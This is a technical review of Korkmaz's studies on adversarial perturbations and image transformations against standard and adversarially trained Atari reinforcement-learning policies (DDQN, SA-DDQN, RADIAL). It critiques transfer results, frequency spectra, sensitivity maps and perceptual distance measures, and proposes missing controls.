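Korkmaz (2022) computed directions on DDQN policies, rescaled them to length $\kappa$ and added them to every observation of SA-DDQN policies. For RoadRunner and Pong, the direction from another game came from a CrazyClimber policy. The table lists the impacts, and its last two columns repeat her elastic-net results for standard policies.

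| Target game | SA-DDQN, Gaussian noise | SA-DDQN, same game | SA-DDQN, other game | DDQN, same game | DDQN, other game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.816 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.0 | 0.659 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 | 0.764 | 0.496 |

All six borrowed directions harmed the SA-DDQN policies much more than noise did. In Pong, the direction from the same game lowered the policy's score to the worst possible value, and the CrazyClimber direction would lower it to about −7 if the clean score is 21.

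Adversarial training may still have helped. The impact of directions from other games is 0.26 to 0.29 lower for SA-DDQN than for DDQN in all three games. This comparison is fairly well controlled because the source and target networks differ in both cases, although the source games may not match. The same-game comparison is harder to interpret because the direction used against DDQN came from the policy under attack, while the one used against SA-DDQN came from a different network. Some of the fall in RoadRunner from 0.961 to 0.397 could therefore come from the change of network. Transferring directions between two separately trained DDQN policies would have separated this effect from that of adversarial training.

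She also doesn't state which search produced the directions for this test. The BankHeist result suggests it was the elastic-net search, since Carlini-Wagner directions from that game had an impact of only 0.118 even on the policy they came from.

Korkmaz concludes that SA-DDQN policies learn non-robust features similar to those of ordinary policies. This fits poorly with one result in RoadRunner, where the direction from CrazyClimber did more harm than the direction from RoadRunner itself, by more than five times the standard error of the difference (calculated for this reference). If the directions represented patterns that help a policy play RoadRunner, a RoadRunner policy should be a better source of them. The similarity between SA-DDQN and ordinary policies is also limited evidence of independence from the training algorithm, because SA-DDQN is DDQN with one extra term in its loss.

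It is unclear whether these perturbations lie inside the certificate, because Korkmaz gives neither $\kappa$ nor the largest change to any pixel. If every action of a policy is certified, a perturbation within the limit can't change the first action of an episode, so the game reaches the same second state as in clean play. The action there is also certified, and the same reasoning applies to every later state, so the impact would be zero. The impact of 1.0 in Pong therefore means either that some pixel changed by more than one grey level or that Korkmaz's Pong policy was less fully certified than the one in the 2020 paper.

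It seems more likely that the perturbation was outside the limit. Korkmaz chose $\kappa$ by how much Gaussian noise a policy could tolerate, and Atari policies can tolerate a lot. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 barely affected Kos and Song's Pong policy. On an input of 28,224 values, that noise would have a Euclidean length of about 1.9, nearly three times that of the longest certified perturbation (also calculated for this reference). Their network and input were different, so this is only a rough guide. If $\kappa$ was near that size, the table describes perturbations that SA-DDQN was never trained to resist, so it does not show that the certificate fails.

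In RoadRunner, more than half the actions in the 2020 experiments had no certificate, so damage could also occur within the limit there. Yet the same-game direction did the least harm in RoadRunner and the most in Pong, which was fully certified. Certification at one grey level does not seem to predict resistance to longer steps, though this is weak evidence from three games and possibly different networks.

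Korkmaz took all the directions in this test from standard policies, and did not try computing one on an SA-DDQN policy and adding it to other policies' observations. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reports that, in image classifiers, perturbations aimed at a chosen wrong label transferred much better when the source classifier had been trained to be slightly robust. This held even between convolutional networks and transformers. If policies behave the same way, tests that use only standard sources underestimate how much transfer is possible.

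### Lower spatial frequencies

The 2021 study examined what the perturbations look like. Any pattern of 84 by 84 pixels can be written as a sum of waves, each with a horizontal and a vertical frequency. Low-frequency waves produce broad light and dark areas, while the highest-frequency waves alternate between light and dark from one pixel to the next. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the pattern contains.

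In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) ran the Carlini-Wagner search on DDQN and SA-DDQN policies for RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. She required each perturbation to change the policy's action while altering every value by less than 1/255. For each frequency $f$, she summed the energy of the Fourier components whose higher frequency, horizontal or vertical, was $f$, and averaged the sums over the perturbations. In all three games, the perturbations for SA-DDQN policies had a larger share of their energy at low frequencies than those for DDQN policies. She presents the result as curves and gives no number for the size of the shift.

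Image classifiers show the same tendency. Yin and others (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial training moved perturbations towards lower frequencies. It also made classifiers less robust to low-frequency corruptions, such as fog, and more robust to high-frequency ones. Korkmaz's finding is more credible because another group found the same tendency in a different task.

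A plausible reason for the shift is that an adversary limited to one grey level can reverse any pattern with less contrast than that, so an adversarially trained policy has to rely on patterns with stronger contrast. In an Atari game, these are mostly objects and areas several pixels across, which contain a lot of low-frequency energy. A perturbation has to be broad too to cancel their influence.

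The 1/255 limit on perturbation size complicates the comparison because it filters which states enter the sample. For a standard policy, the search probably finds a successful perturbation within that limit in most states, whereas for an SA-DDQN policy it does so only where training has worked least well. The two spectra may therefore reflect different game situations as well as different policies. Running the search on the same recorded states for both policies, with no upper limit on the perturbation, would remove the difference in situations.

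The other complication is Korkmaz's report that the Carlini-Wagner search overcame the certified defence within the certified bound. That is possible in RoadRunner, where many actions have no certificate, but Zhang and Chen's group certified every action in Freeway. No perturbation within the bound can change a certified action. So unless one of the calculations was wrong, Korkmaz's Freeway policy was not certified to the same extent. She reports no certification rates for her networks. Her spectra may therefore describe policies that are less protected than the word "certified" suggests.

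### Single-pixel maps

The same paper takes a second approach that involves no search. Korkmaz sets one pixel at a time to zero, which makes it black, and records what the policy does. Let $Z_{i,j}(s)$ be the state $s$ with pixel $(i,j)$ blackened. The first of her two maps, KMAP, is

$$\mathcal{K}(i,j)=Q(s,a^*(s))-Q\big(s,\ \arg\max_a Q(Z_{i,j}(s),a)\big).$$

The calculation finds the action that the policy would choose with the pixel blackened, then looks up that action's Q-value on the clean screen. If the action stays the same, the result is zero. KMAP therefore picks out the pixels that can change the action on their own, and weights each by how much the change lowers the network's estimate of reward.

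The second map, HMAP, compares action probabilities, which it obtains from the Q-values as a share proportional to $e^{Q/T}$ for some constant $T$:

$$\mathcal{H}(i,j)=-\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,\log \pi(Z_{i,j}(s),a).$$

Korkmaz summarises each map by two numbers. The first, sparsity, is the map's $L_1$ norm divided by its $L_2$ norm. It ranges from 1, when a single pixel has all the weight, to 84, when all 7,056 pixels have equal weight, so a lower number means a sparser map. A map with equal values on $k$ pixels and zero elsewhere has a sparsity of $\sqrt{k}$, so squaring the sparsity gives an equivalent number of pixels. The second is the entropy of the map after a softmax, which turns each value into a share proportional to its exponential. The entropy is $\ln 7056$, or 8.86, for an even map and near zero for a map with one dominant pixel.

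The table gives both summaries for KMAP. The equivalent pixel counts were calculated for this reference.

| Game | Training | Sparsity | Equivalent pixels | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Standard | 53.7 | 2,887 | 8.83 |
| Freeway | Adversarial | 20.5 | 419 | 0.08 |
| BankHeist | Standard | 38.4 | 1,475 | 0.006 |
| BankHeist | Adversarial | 4.9 | 24 | below 0.001 |
| RoadRunner | Standard | 33.1 | 1,099 | 1.23 |
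| RoadRunner | Adversarial | 11.3 | 128 | 0.70 |
| Pong | Standard | 49.8 | 2,480 | 8.86 |
| Pong | Adversarial | 2.0 | 4 | 8.57 |

In every game, adversarial training made the map much sparser, as the linear model predicts. But sparsity stays the same if every value in a map doubles or halves, so it doesn't measure the policy's overall sensitivity. A policy that withstands nearly every single-pixel change will also have a sparse map, because most of its values will be zero. The fall in Pong from the equivalent of 2,480 pixels to 4 could therefore just mean that the training worked. The sum of each map, as a share of the policy's typical Q-value, would help to distinguish more concentrated sensitivity from lower overall sensitivity.

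The entropy figures deserve little weight because they depend on the units of the map. If one pixel's value is 10 higher than another's, a softmax gives it about 22,000 times the share, whether the values are 0 and 10 or 1,000 and 1,010. In adversarially trained Pong, the map is equivalent to 4 pixels by sparsity but about 5,250 by entropy. In standard BankHeist, the figures are 1,475 and 1 (calculated for this reference). The published algorithm also adds each result to a running total, so the entropy can change with the number of states recorded.

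HMAP carries almost no information about location. Its sparsity is between 83.9 and 84 for all eight policies, where 84 means a perfectly even map. The map's values typically differ from their average by less than 0.2% in seven of the policies and by about 4.5% in the eighth, the adversarially trained Freeway policy (calculated for this reference).

This follows from the definition, in which the cross-entropy is the sum of two parts: the entropy of the policy's action probabilities on the clean screen, and a measure of how far blackening the pixel shifts them. The first part is the same for every pixel, and here it is so much larger than the second that it hides it. Subtracting the first part would leave a usable map. The entropy of HMAP after the softmax is also close to its maximum for six policies. It falls to about 0.55 for the adversarially trained Freeway and BankHeist policies, where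 a few pixels must have slightly higher values than the rest of a nearly uniform map. Korkmaz considers KMAP the better guide.

She also describes where the sensitive pixels lie. In RoadRunner, the standard policy's sensitive pixels form several rows in a part of the screen that the player can't reach, while the adversarially trained policy's form a column elsewhere. In Freeway, the standard policy is sensitive in the area where it plays, but the SA-DDQN policy's sensitivity map shows a regular grid. She suggests that adversarial training separates a policy's vulnerabilities from the features that matter for playing well.

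The regular grid of important pixels could simply come from the network's first-layer filters, which move across the image in four-pixel steps. Nothing in Freeway is likely to produce such a grid. Korkmaz doesn't give the grid's spacing, but if it is four pixels, the pattern probably comes from the network's design rather than the game.

BankHeist is the exception, because adversarial training does not move its sensitive pixels far. Korkmaz finds the maps for the standard and SA-DDQN policies similar and takes this to mean that some vulnerabilities survive the training. The areas she compares cover rows 3 to 7 and columns 23 to 25 for the standard policy, and rows 6 to 10 and columns 29 to 31 for the SA-DDQN policy. They have the same shape but share no pixels. She identifies the area as the fuel gauge. The player loses a life when the fuel runs out, so we would expect a competent policy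 to be sensitive to the gauge, which is a feature any person can see.

KMAP blackens pixels, which changes a white pixel by 255 grey levels and leaves a black pixel unchanged. It therefore measures the effect of large, visible changes to bright pixels. This can show which parts of the screen a policy depends on, but it is poor evidence about non-robust features, because a feature is non-robust only if a tiny change can reverse it.

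### Where the leading gradient direction moves

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) returns to small perturbations and finds the principal non-Lipschitz direction, the single direction that best matches the loss gradients over many states, for SA-DDQN policies in BankHeist, Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. Images show that these directions are concentrated much more tightly than under standard training, and at different pixels. The tighter concentration again agrees with the linear model. The evidence for the change of location is only visual, since Korkmaz does not report a feature correlation quotient between the standard and adversarially trained policies.

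She also recorded the squared length of the gradient in each state for RoadRunner, Pong and Freeway. In RoadRunner and Freeway, it varied much more from state to state for the SA-DDQN policy, with sharp spikes. She calls this "extreme instability" and treats it as a drawback of adversarial training.

Spikes of this kind can appear even when a policy has become less sensitive everywhere. In the earlier example of two states with leads of 0.1 and 3, the gradient was 10 times as long in the state with the narrow lead. If adversarial training widens the second lead to 6 and leaves the first alone, the ratio rises to about 190 (calculated for this reference), even though the first state is no more sensitive than before and the second is much less so. Korkmaz plots standardised gradients, so her curves show the relative size of the swings but not which policy is more sensitive in a typical state.

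The spikes also affect the leading direction, which depends on squared gradients. In the example, the first state's weight relative to the second would rise from 100 to about 37,000. For an SA-DDQN policy, the leading direction may describe only the few states in which the policy is close to indifferent. If so, its move to new pixels could reflect a change in which states dominate the calculation. Korkmaz could check this by scaling all gradients to length 1, or by computing the quotient between two unperturbed sets of states for the SA-DDQN policies, as she did for the standard ones.

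In the Fourier transform of the leading direction, the larger values are spread more evenly and smoothly across frequencies for SA-DDQN policies than for standard policies, and the two spectra stretch along perpendicular axes. An even, smooth spread is natural for a direction concentrated on few pixels, since a single bright pixel contains every frequency equally. But it is hard to reconcile with the 2021 finding that perturbations for SA-DDQN policies shifted towards low frequencies.

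Both results are possible if the sensitive area is a compact patch. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels covers 1.4% of the screen, and most of its energy lies below about 8 cycles per screen width, out of a maximum of 42 (calculated for this reference). Neither study reports how wide the sensitive areas are, so the patch is a guess. The studies also examined different vectors. The 2021 spectra come from complete perturbations in individual states, found by a search that minimises length, while the 2024 spectra come from a summary of gradients, which describe only the first small step of a perturbation.

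### "The same" directions and "disjoint" ones

The 2022 claim that the directions are the same is based on impact scores, and the 2024 claim that they are disjoint is based on images of the leading direction. These are different measurements, so both sets of results can be correct.

Suppose, in the earlier linear example, that adversarial training has moved 99% of the squared length of a policy's weight difference onto new pixels and left 1% along a direction taken from a standard policy. An image of the weight difference would show only the new pixels, and a viewer would reasonably call the two patterns disjoint. Yet the standard policy's direction would still have a cosine of 0.1 with the weight difference, which was enough for transfer at a step length of 0.80 in that example.

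The leading direction also leaves out part of each gradient. If it captures 40% of the gradients' total squared length, the other 60% lies in directions that the image doesn't show, and a borrowed perturbation can affect the policy along any of them. The perturbation could therefore transfer even if it had no pixels in common with the leading direction.

The 2022 conclusion is worded too strongly. Since even weakly aligned directions can transfer, the impact scores can't establish that the directions are "the exact same", and the 2024 images make it unlikely that the most sensitive ones are. The word "disjoint" is also too strong, since it describes only how the images look. Calculating Korkmaz's quotient between a DDQN and an SA-DDQN policy on the same screens could replace both descriptions with a number.

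Together, the four comparisons support at most the conclusion that SA-DDQN moves and concentrates the most sensitive directions and leaves enough overlap for large perturbations along borrowed directions to do harm. All four comparisons come from Korkmaz, and each covers three or four games.

### Later training methods

Methods developed since SA-DDQN (2020) could affect the sensitive directions differently. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) builds on the same adversary, which alters only what the agent sees. It defines the optimal adversary as the one that minimizes a policy's expected reward. Training alternates between improving an adversary against the current policy and improving the policy against that adversary. According to the paper, the 2020 work gave no explicit algorithm for finding the best policy under such an attack,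 and found that there may be no best policy that depends only on the current observation.

The SA-DDQN penalty discourages any change of action, while a learned adversary gains only from changes that reduce the policy's reward. A policy trained against such an adversary may therefore keep decision boundaries very close to ordinary screens wherever the actions on either side are equally good. The Carlini-Wagner search looks for the nearest change of action, so it would then tend to return harmless directions. For such policies, a low impact could mean that the search stopped at an unimportant boundary while more damaging directions lay slightly further away.

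*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Loss* is closer to SA-DDQN and trains on bounds for how much permitted perturbations could raise the loss. *Efficient Adversarial Training Without Attacking* (2022) estimates a policy's worst-case reward directly and trains the policy to improve it, without having to train a separate adversary. Korkmaz's comparisons don't include any of these methods, so her findings about concentration, frequency and spikes apply to SA-DDQN and may not extend to adversarial training in general.

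Comparing the methods is difficult because each study tends to use its own attacks, perturbation sizes and measures. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, describe this as a general problem in the field and offer a shared software library to address it. Their benchmark covers 192 combinations of attack and defence on a simulated lunar lander and a driving task. The defences work on the observations of an already trained policy and don't change its training. Some did more damage than the attacks they were meant to stop, while temporal smoothing, which averages the last three observations, performed well throughout.

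That success may not carry over to shared directions. The attacks in the benchmark compute a new perturbation for each observation, and averaging can cancel perturbations that differ. But if the same $\delta$ is added to three observations, their average is also shifted by exactly $\delta$. Another defence in the library, which takes the median of the last five observations, also fails to remove a fixed $\delta$.

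The two tasks are also a poor setting for studying high-sensitivity directions. Their observations consist of 8 and 25 numbers, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.35 or 0.2 with any given direction, compared with 0.006 for an Atari screen (calculated for this reference). With so few dimensions, random noise has a substantial component along a policy's most sensitive direction, so the contrast with noise that defines a high-sensitivity direction largely disappears.

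## Image changes computed without access to any policy

The adversarial directions discussed so far come from searches that need a network's weights. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Korkmaz tested much simpler changes to the screen that require no network, such as a slight rotation. These changes lowered scores in five Atari games about as much as Carlini-Wagner perturbations did, and sometimes more. If a policy fails under a change made without any network, it may also fail under a perturbation computed from another game's network, even if the two networks have learned nothing in common.

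### Six changes to the screen

Korkmaz used six kinds of change:

- **Brightness and contrast:** multiply every pixel by $\alpha$ and add $\beta$.
- **Blur:** replace each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels.
- **Rotation:** turn the picture by 1.4 to 5 degrees.
- **Shift:** move the picture by one or two pixels.
- **Compression:** discard fine detail, as a heavily compressed photograph does.
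- **Perspective:** move the corners of the picture by up to three pixels.

She also changed her definition of high sensitivity. Let $\xi(s)$ be the difference between the altered screen and the original, and let $d$ be a measure of how different they look. The change counts if, for chosen limits $\epsilon$ and $\delta$,

$$d\big(s,\,s+\xi(s)\big)\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[R(\xi)]<\delta\,\mathbb{E}[R(0)].$$

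Unlike the fixed vector in her 2022 definition, $\xi$ can differ from screen to screen, as it does for a rotation. A limit on visual difference replaces the random control.

The table gives impacts in three of the games, with the visual distance from the original screen in brackets.

| Change | JamesBond | BankHeist | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.451 (0.262) | 0.982 (0.066) | 0.995 (0.613) |
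| Brightness and contrast | 0.913 (0.011) | 0.966 (0.031) | 1.000 (0.219) |
| Blur | 0.635 (0.071) | 0.979 (0.167) | 1.000 (0.035) |
| Rotation | 0.635 (0.028) | 0.997 (0.052) | 0.990 (0.102) |
| Shift | 0.865 (0.065) | 0.985 (0.049) | 1.000 (0.246) |
| Compression | 0.884 (0.133) | 0.980 (0.024) | 0.962 (0.251) |
| Perspective | 0.865 (0.012) | 0.998 (0.040) | 0.996 (0.014) |

In BankHeist and Pong, every change was nearly as harmful as possible, so the small differences between their impacts mean little. In BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees, which moves the middle of each screen edge by about one pixel, was enough to do this much harm.

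The difference between the changes is clearer in JamesBond, despite the large standard error of the Carlini-Wagner impact (0.231). The policy averaged 285 points under Carlini-Wagner perturbations and 45 under the brightness and contrast change. The impacts imply a clean score of about 520 (calculated for this reference).

The Carlini-Wagner baseline varies between studies, however. In 2022, Korkmaz computed a new perturbation for every JamesBond state and measured an impact of only 0.038. The two studies define the lowest possible score differently, and they may also have used different networks and perturbation lengths.

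The strengths of the image changes also vary between games, with rotation ranging from 1.4 degrees in BankHeist to 5 in TimePilot. If Korkmaz chose these strengths by watching the score, the changes depended partly on the policies, although she needed no access to their weights.

### How the visual distance works

The measure is LPIPS, which Korkmaz had used in 2022 to compare the appearance of different games. At each position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$ in an image-recognition network, it scales the list of filter responses to length 1, giving $\hat y^l_{hw}$, and then computes

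$$d(s,\hat s)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot\big(\hat y^l_{hw}(s)-\hat y^l_{hw}(\hat s)\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer, and $w_l$ is a fixed set of weights, one for each filter.

Because of this scaling, a large change in contrast can produce a small distance. Suppose two filters respond to an edge with strengths 3 and 4, and doubling the contrast raises these to 6 and 8. Both pairs become (0.6, 0.8) after scaling, so the distance is zero. Adding the same brightness to every pixel also does not change the response of a filter that only compares neighbouring pixels.

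A faint pattern on a blank background can have the opposite effect. If it changes the two responses from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1), scaling turns these pairs into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are as far apart as the responses to two different edges. (Both examples were made up for this reference.) Atari screens contain large blank areas, which may be why the Carlini-Wagner perturbations in Pong have a distance of 0.613.

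Across the five games, 27 of the 30 image changes had a smaller distance than the Carlini-Wagner perturbations in the same game. The exceptions were blur in BankHeist and TimePilot, and compression in TimePilot. One of the rotation distances may be a copying error, because Pong and TimePilot have the same distance and standard error even though their rotation angles differed (3 and 5 degrees).

### The result depends on the ruler

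The image changes are very large when measured by Euclidean distance. The published brightness settings only make sense if pixels run from 0 to 255. In Riverraid, for example, Korkmaz multiplied each value by 2.4 and subtracted 275. If she clipped the results to the valid range, every pixel darker than 115 became black and every pixel brighter than 220 became white.

On this scale, adding 40 to every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame is a step of length 84 × 40 = 3,360. Changing every pixel by one grey level, the most that SA-DDQN's certificate covers, is a step of length 84. For the four-frame input on a 0-to-1 scale, these lengths become 26.4 and 0.66. These figures, calculated for this reference, leave out the contrast change, which also alters most pixels.

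A uniform shift of 40 levels would probably not meet the 2022 definition. Random noise of the same length would also typically change each pixel by 40 levels, more than five times the typical change in the noise that severely reduced the score of Kos and Song's Pong policy (also calculated for this reference). If a policy fails under both the shift and the noise, its failure doesn't show that the shift's direction is special.

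Geometric changes can also have a large Euclidean length. If a vertical edge 84 pixels tall has a contrast of 100 grey levels, moving it sideways by one pixel changes 84 pixels by 100 levels each. The length of this change is 917, about 11 times that of changing every pixel in an 84 × 84 frame by one level, although a viewer might not notice the shift.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) independently compares distance measures in Freeway. Besides LPIPS, it uses SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. It also uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds images) trained on ordinary Freeway screens. This error is larger for images unlike the training screens.

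| Change in Freeway | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | Autoencoder error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, up to 1 grey level | 0.002 | 0.997 | 3.45 |
| PGD, up to 15 grey levels | 0.167 | 0.746 | 4.36 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.046 | 0.943 | 15.30 |
| Blur | 0.354 | 0.597 | 5.81 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 0.035 | 0.824 | 6.41 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 0.074 | 0.605 | 9.32 |

A one-pixel shift is closer to the original image than the stronger PGD perturbation is by LPIPS, but further away by SSIM. The brightness and contrast change is the closest of the four image changes to the original by SSIM and the furthest from ordinary screens by autoencoder error.

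The weaker PGD perturbation is the closest to the original on all three measures. In a separate test by Sun's group, a PGD attack with the same limit lowered the score of an undefended Pong policy trained with PPO from 21 to −21. Korkmaz's finding that image changes are harder to see than adversarial ones therefore applies to the Carlini-Wagner perturbations she used, which had LPIPS distances of 0.066 to 0.613. It may not hold for the smallest adversarial perturbation that lowers the score as much.

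Sun and colleagues also dispute that the larger image changes are imperceptible. They show Pong screens rotated by 3 degrees or shifted by up to two pixels and argue that a person would easily notice the difference. Neither study tested whether human viewers notice these changes.

### Standard and adversarially trained policies

Korkmaz applied the same changes to policies trained with SA-DDQN and with the bound-based method RADIAL. The impacts for the standard policies differ slightly from those in the first table.

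| Change | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | BankHeist, standard | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL | Pong, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
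| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures don't support Korkmaz's conclusion that standard policies are more robust than adversarially trained ones. Neither adversarially trained policy did worse than the standard one by more than 0.04 under any change, and SA-DDQN was almost unaffected by blur in BankHeist. The changes were applied at strengths that had already brought the standard policies close to their lowest scores, so another policy could hardly do worse.

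She bases this conclusion on a second experiment, in which she varied the strength of the rotation, compression, brightness and contrast changes. When she added between 3.1 and 20 grey levels to every pixel, the adversarially trained policy collapsed, with an impact close to 1, while the standard policy was hardly affected. She reports the same tendency for the other three changes over a wide range of strengths.

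The collapse doesn't contradict a certificate for changes of one grey level, since even the smallest of these shifts is three times as large. It also fits Korkmaz's 2021 finding that perturbations of SA-DDQN policies move towards low spatial frequencies, because a uniform change in brightness has a frequency of zero. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, so a policy that makes little use of fine detail should tolerate it. In BankHeist, SA-DDQN tolerated blur but RADIAL didn't, and both failed under compression, which also removes fine detail.

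### Later evidence

Two other papers by the same researcher report the finding, but neither tests it independently. *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) presents an early version of the strength curves and names the 2023 study as its full version. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates results from Korkmaz's earlier studies.

Sun and colleagues ran their own partial test in Pong and Freeway, comparing standard DQN with SA-DQN, which adds the same kind of penalty. On unchanged images, the standard policy scored 21.0 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

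| Change | Pong, DQN | Pong, SA-DQN | Freeway, DQN | Freeway, SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

SA-DQN did better in five of the eight comparisons, worse in two and equally badly in one. The largest gap is in Pong under the brightness and contrast change, where Korkmaz's SA-DDQN policy had lost all of its performance. Differences in the networks and in the strength of the image changes may explain the disagreement. Sun's policies also saw one frame at a time instead of four.

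These results are also imprecise. The reported spread is zero for nearly all DQN and SA-DQN scores, so repeated runs seem to have produced identical episodes. There is also no clean score for SA-DQN, so some of its apparent losses in Freeway could come from weaker ordinary play. Still, the results give reason to doubt that adversarial training generally makes policies more vulnerable to image changes. The effect seems to depend on the game, the type of change and its strength.

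### General fragility and the missing control

Korkmaz interprets the 2023 results as evidence that high-sensitivity directions are abundant. This interpretation weakens her earlier argument that transfer between games reveals shared features, because a fragile policy appears to share a weakness with every source.

Shifting the whole Pong image by one pixel leaves the distance between ball and paddle unchanged, as Sun and colleagues point out. A policy that relied only on this distance would play as before, but DQN lost every point after the shift. DQN must therefore depend partly on where objects appear on the screen, which is a visible feature rather than a faint pattern.

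Sun's group also tested DMBP, a defence that uses recent observations to reconstruct the original screen before the policy acts. With DMBP, the Pong scores under the four changes were 20, 20, 14.6 and 17.8. Reconstructing the screen recovered most of the lost performance, so the policy may have failed mainly because the altered screens were unlike those it had trained on.

None of this proves that fragility explains the transfer between games. The image changes were probably much longer than $\kappa$, the length to which Korkmaz rescaled the borrowed directions. The missing control is a structured pattern of length $\kappa$ that no search on a trained network has produced. Researchers could build one in at least two ways:

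- **Scrambled phases:** keep the energy of the borrowed vector at every spatial frequency but randomise where the waves peak. This removes its shapes while preserving how coarse or fine it is.
- **A difference image:** subtract a frame of the source game from the same frame moved by one pixel, then rescale the result to $\kappa$. This gives a pattern with realistic edges.

They could then add each pattern to every observation of the target policy, as Korkmaz did with the borrowed direction. If noise had an impact of 0.05, the structured patterns averaged 0.60, and the borrowed direction reached 0.75, most of the harm would come from structure in general, and only 0.15 of the impact could be specific to the source network. They would need several control patterns, because a single one might be harmless by chance. With 19 patterns, a borrowed direction that was no more harmful than the others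 would still rank first one time in 20.

If $\kappa$ was near 1.9, the rough guide from Kos and Song's noise, a uniform brightness shift of that length would add about three grey levels to every pixel (calculated for this reference). In the brightness curves, the standard policy hardly reacted to shifts of 3.1 to 20 levels, so it doesn't fail under every structured pattern of that length. This is only a partial answer, because the elastic-net vectors that transferred best between games probably have edges or spots, which a uniform shift lacks.

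A shift only slightly longer than this made the adversarially trained policy collapse. A plain brightness change of similar length might therefore have harmed SA-DDQN policies as much as the borrowed directions did, so the harm to these policies is weaker evidence of shared features than the harm to standard ones.
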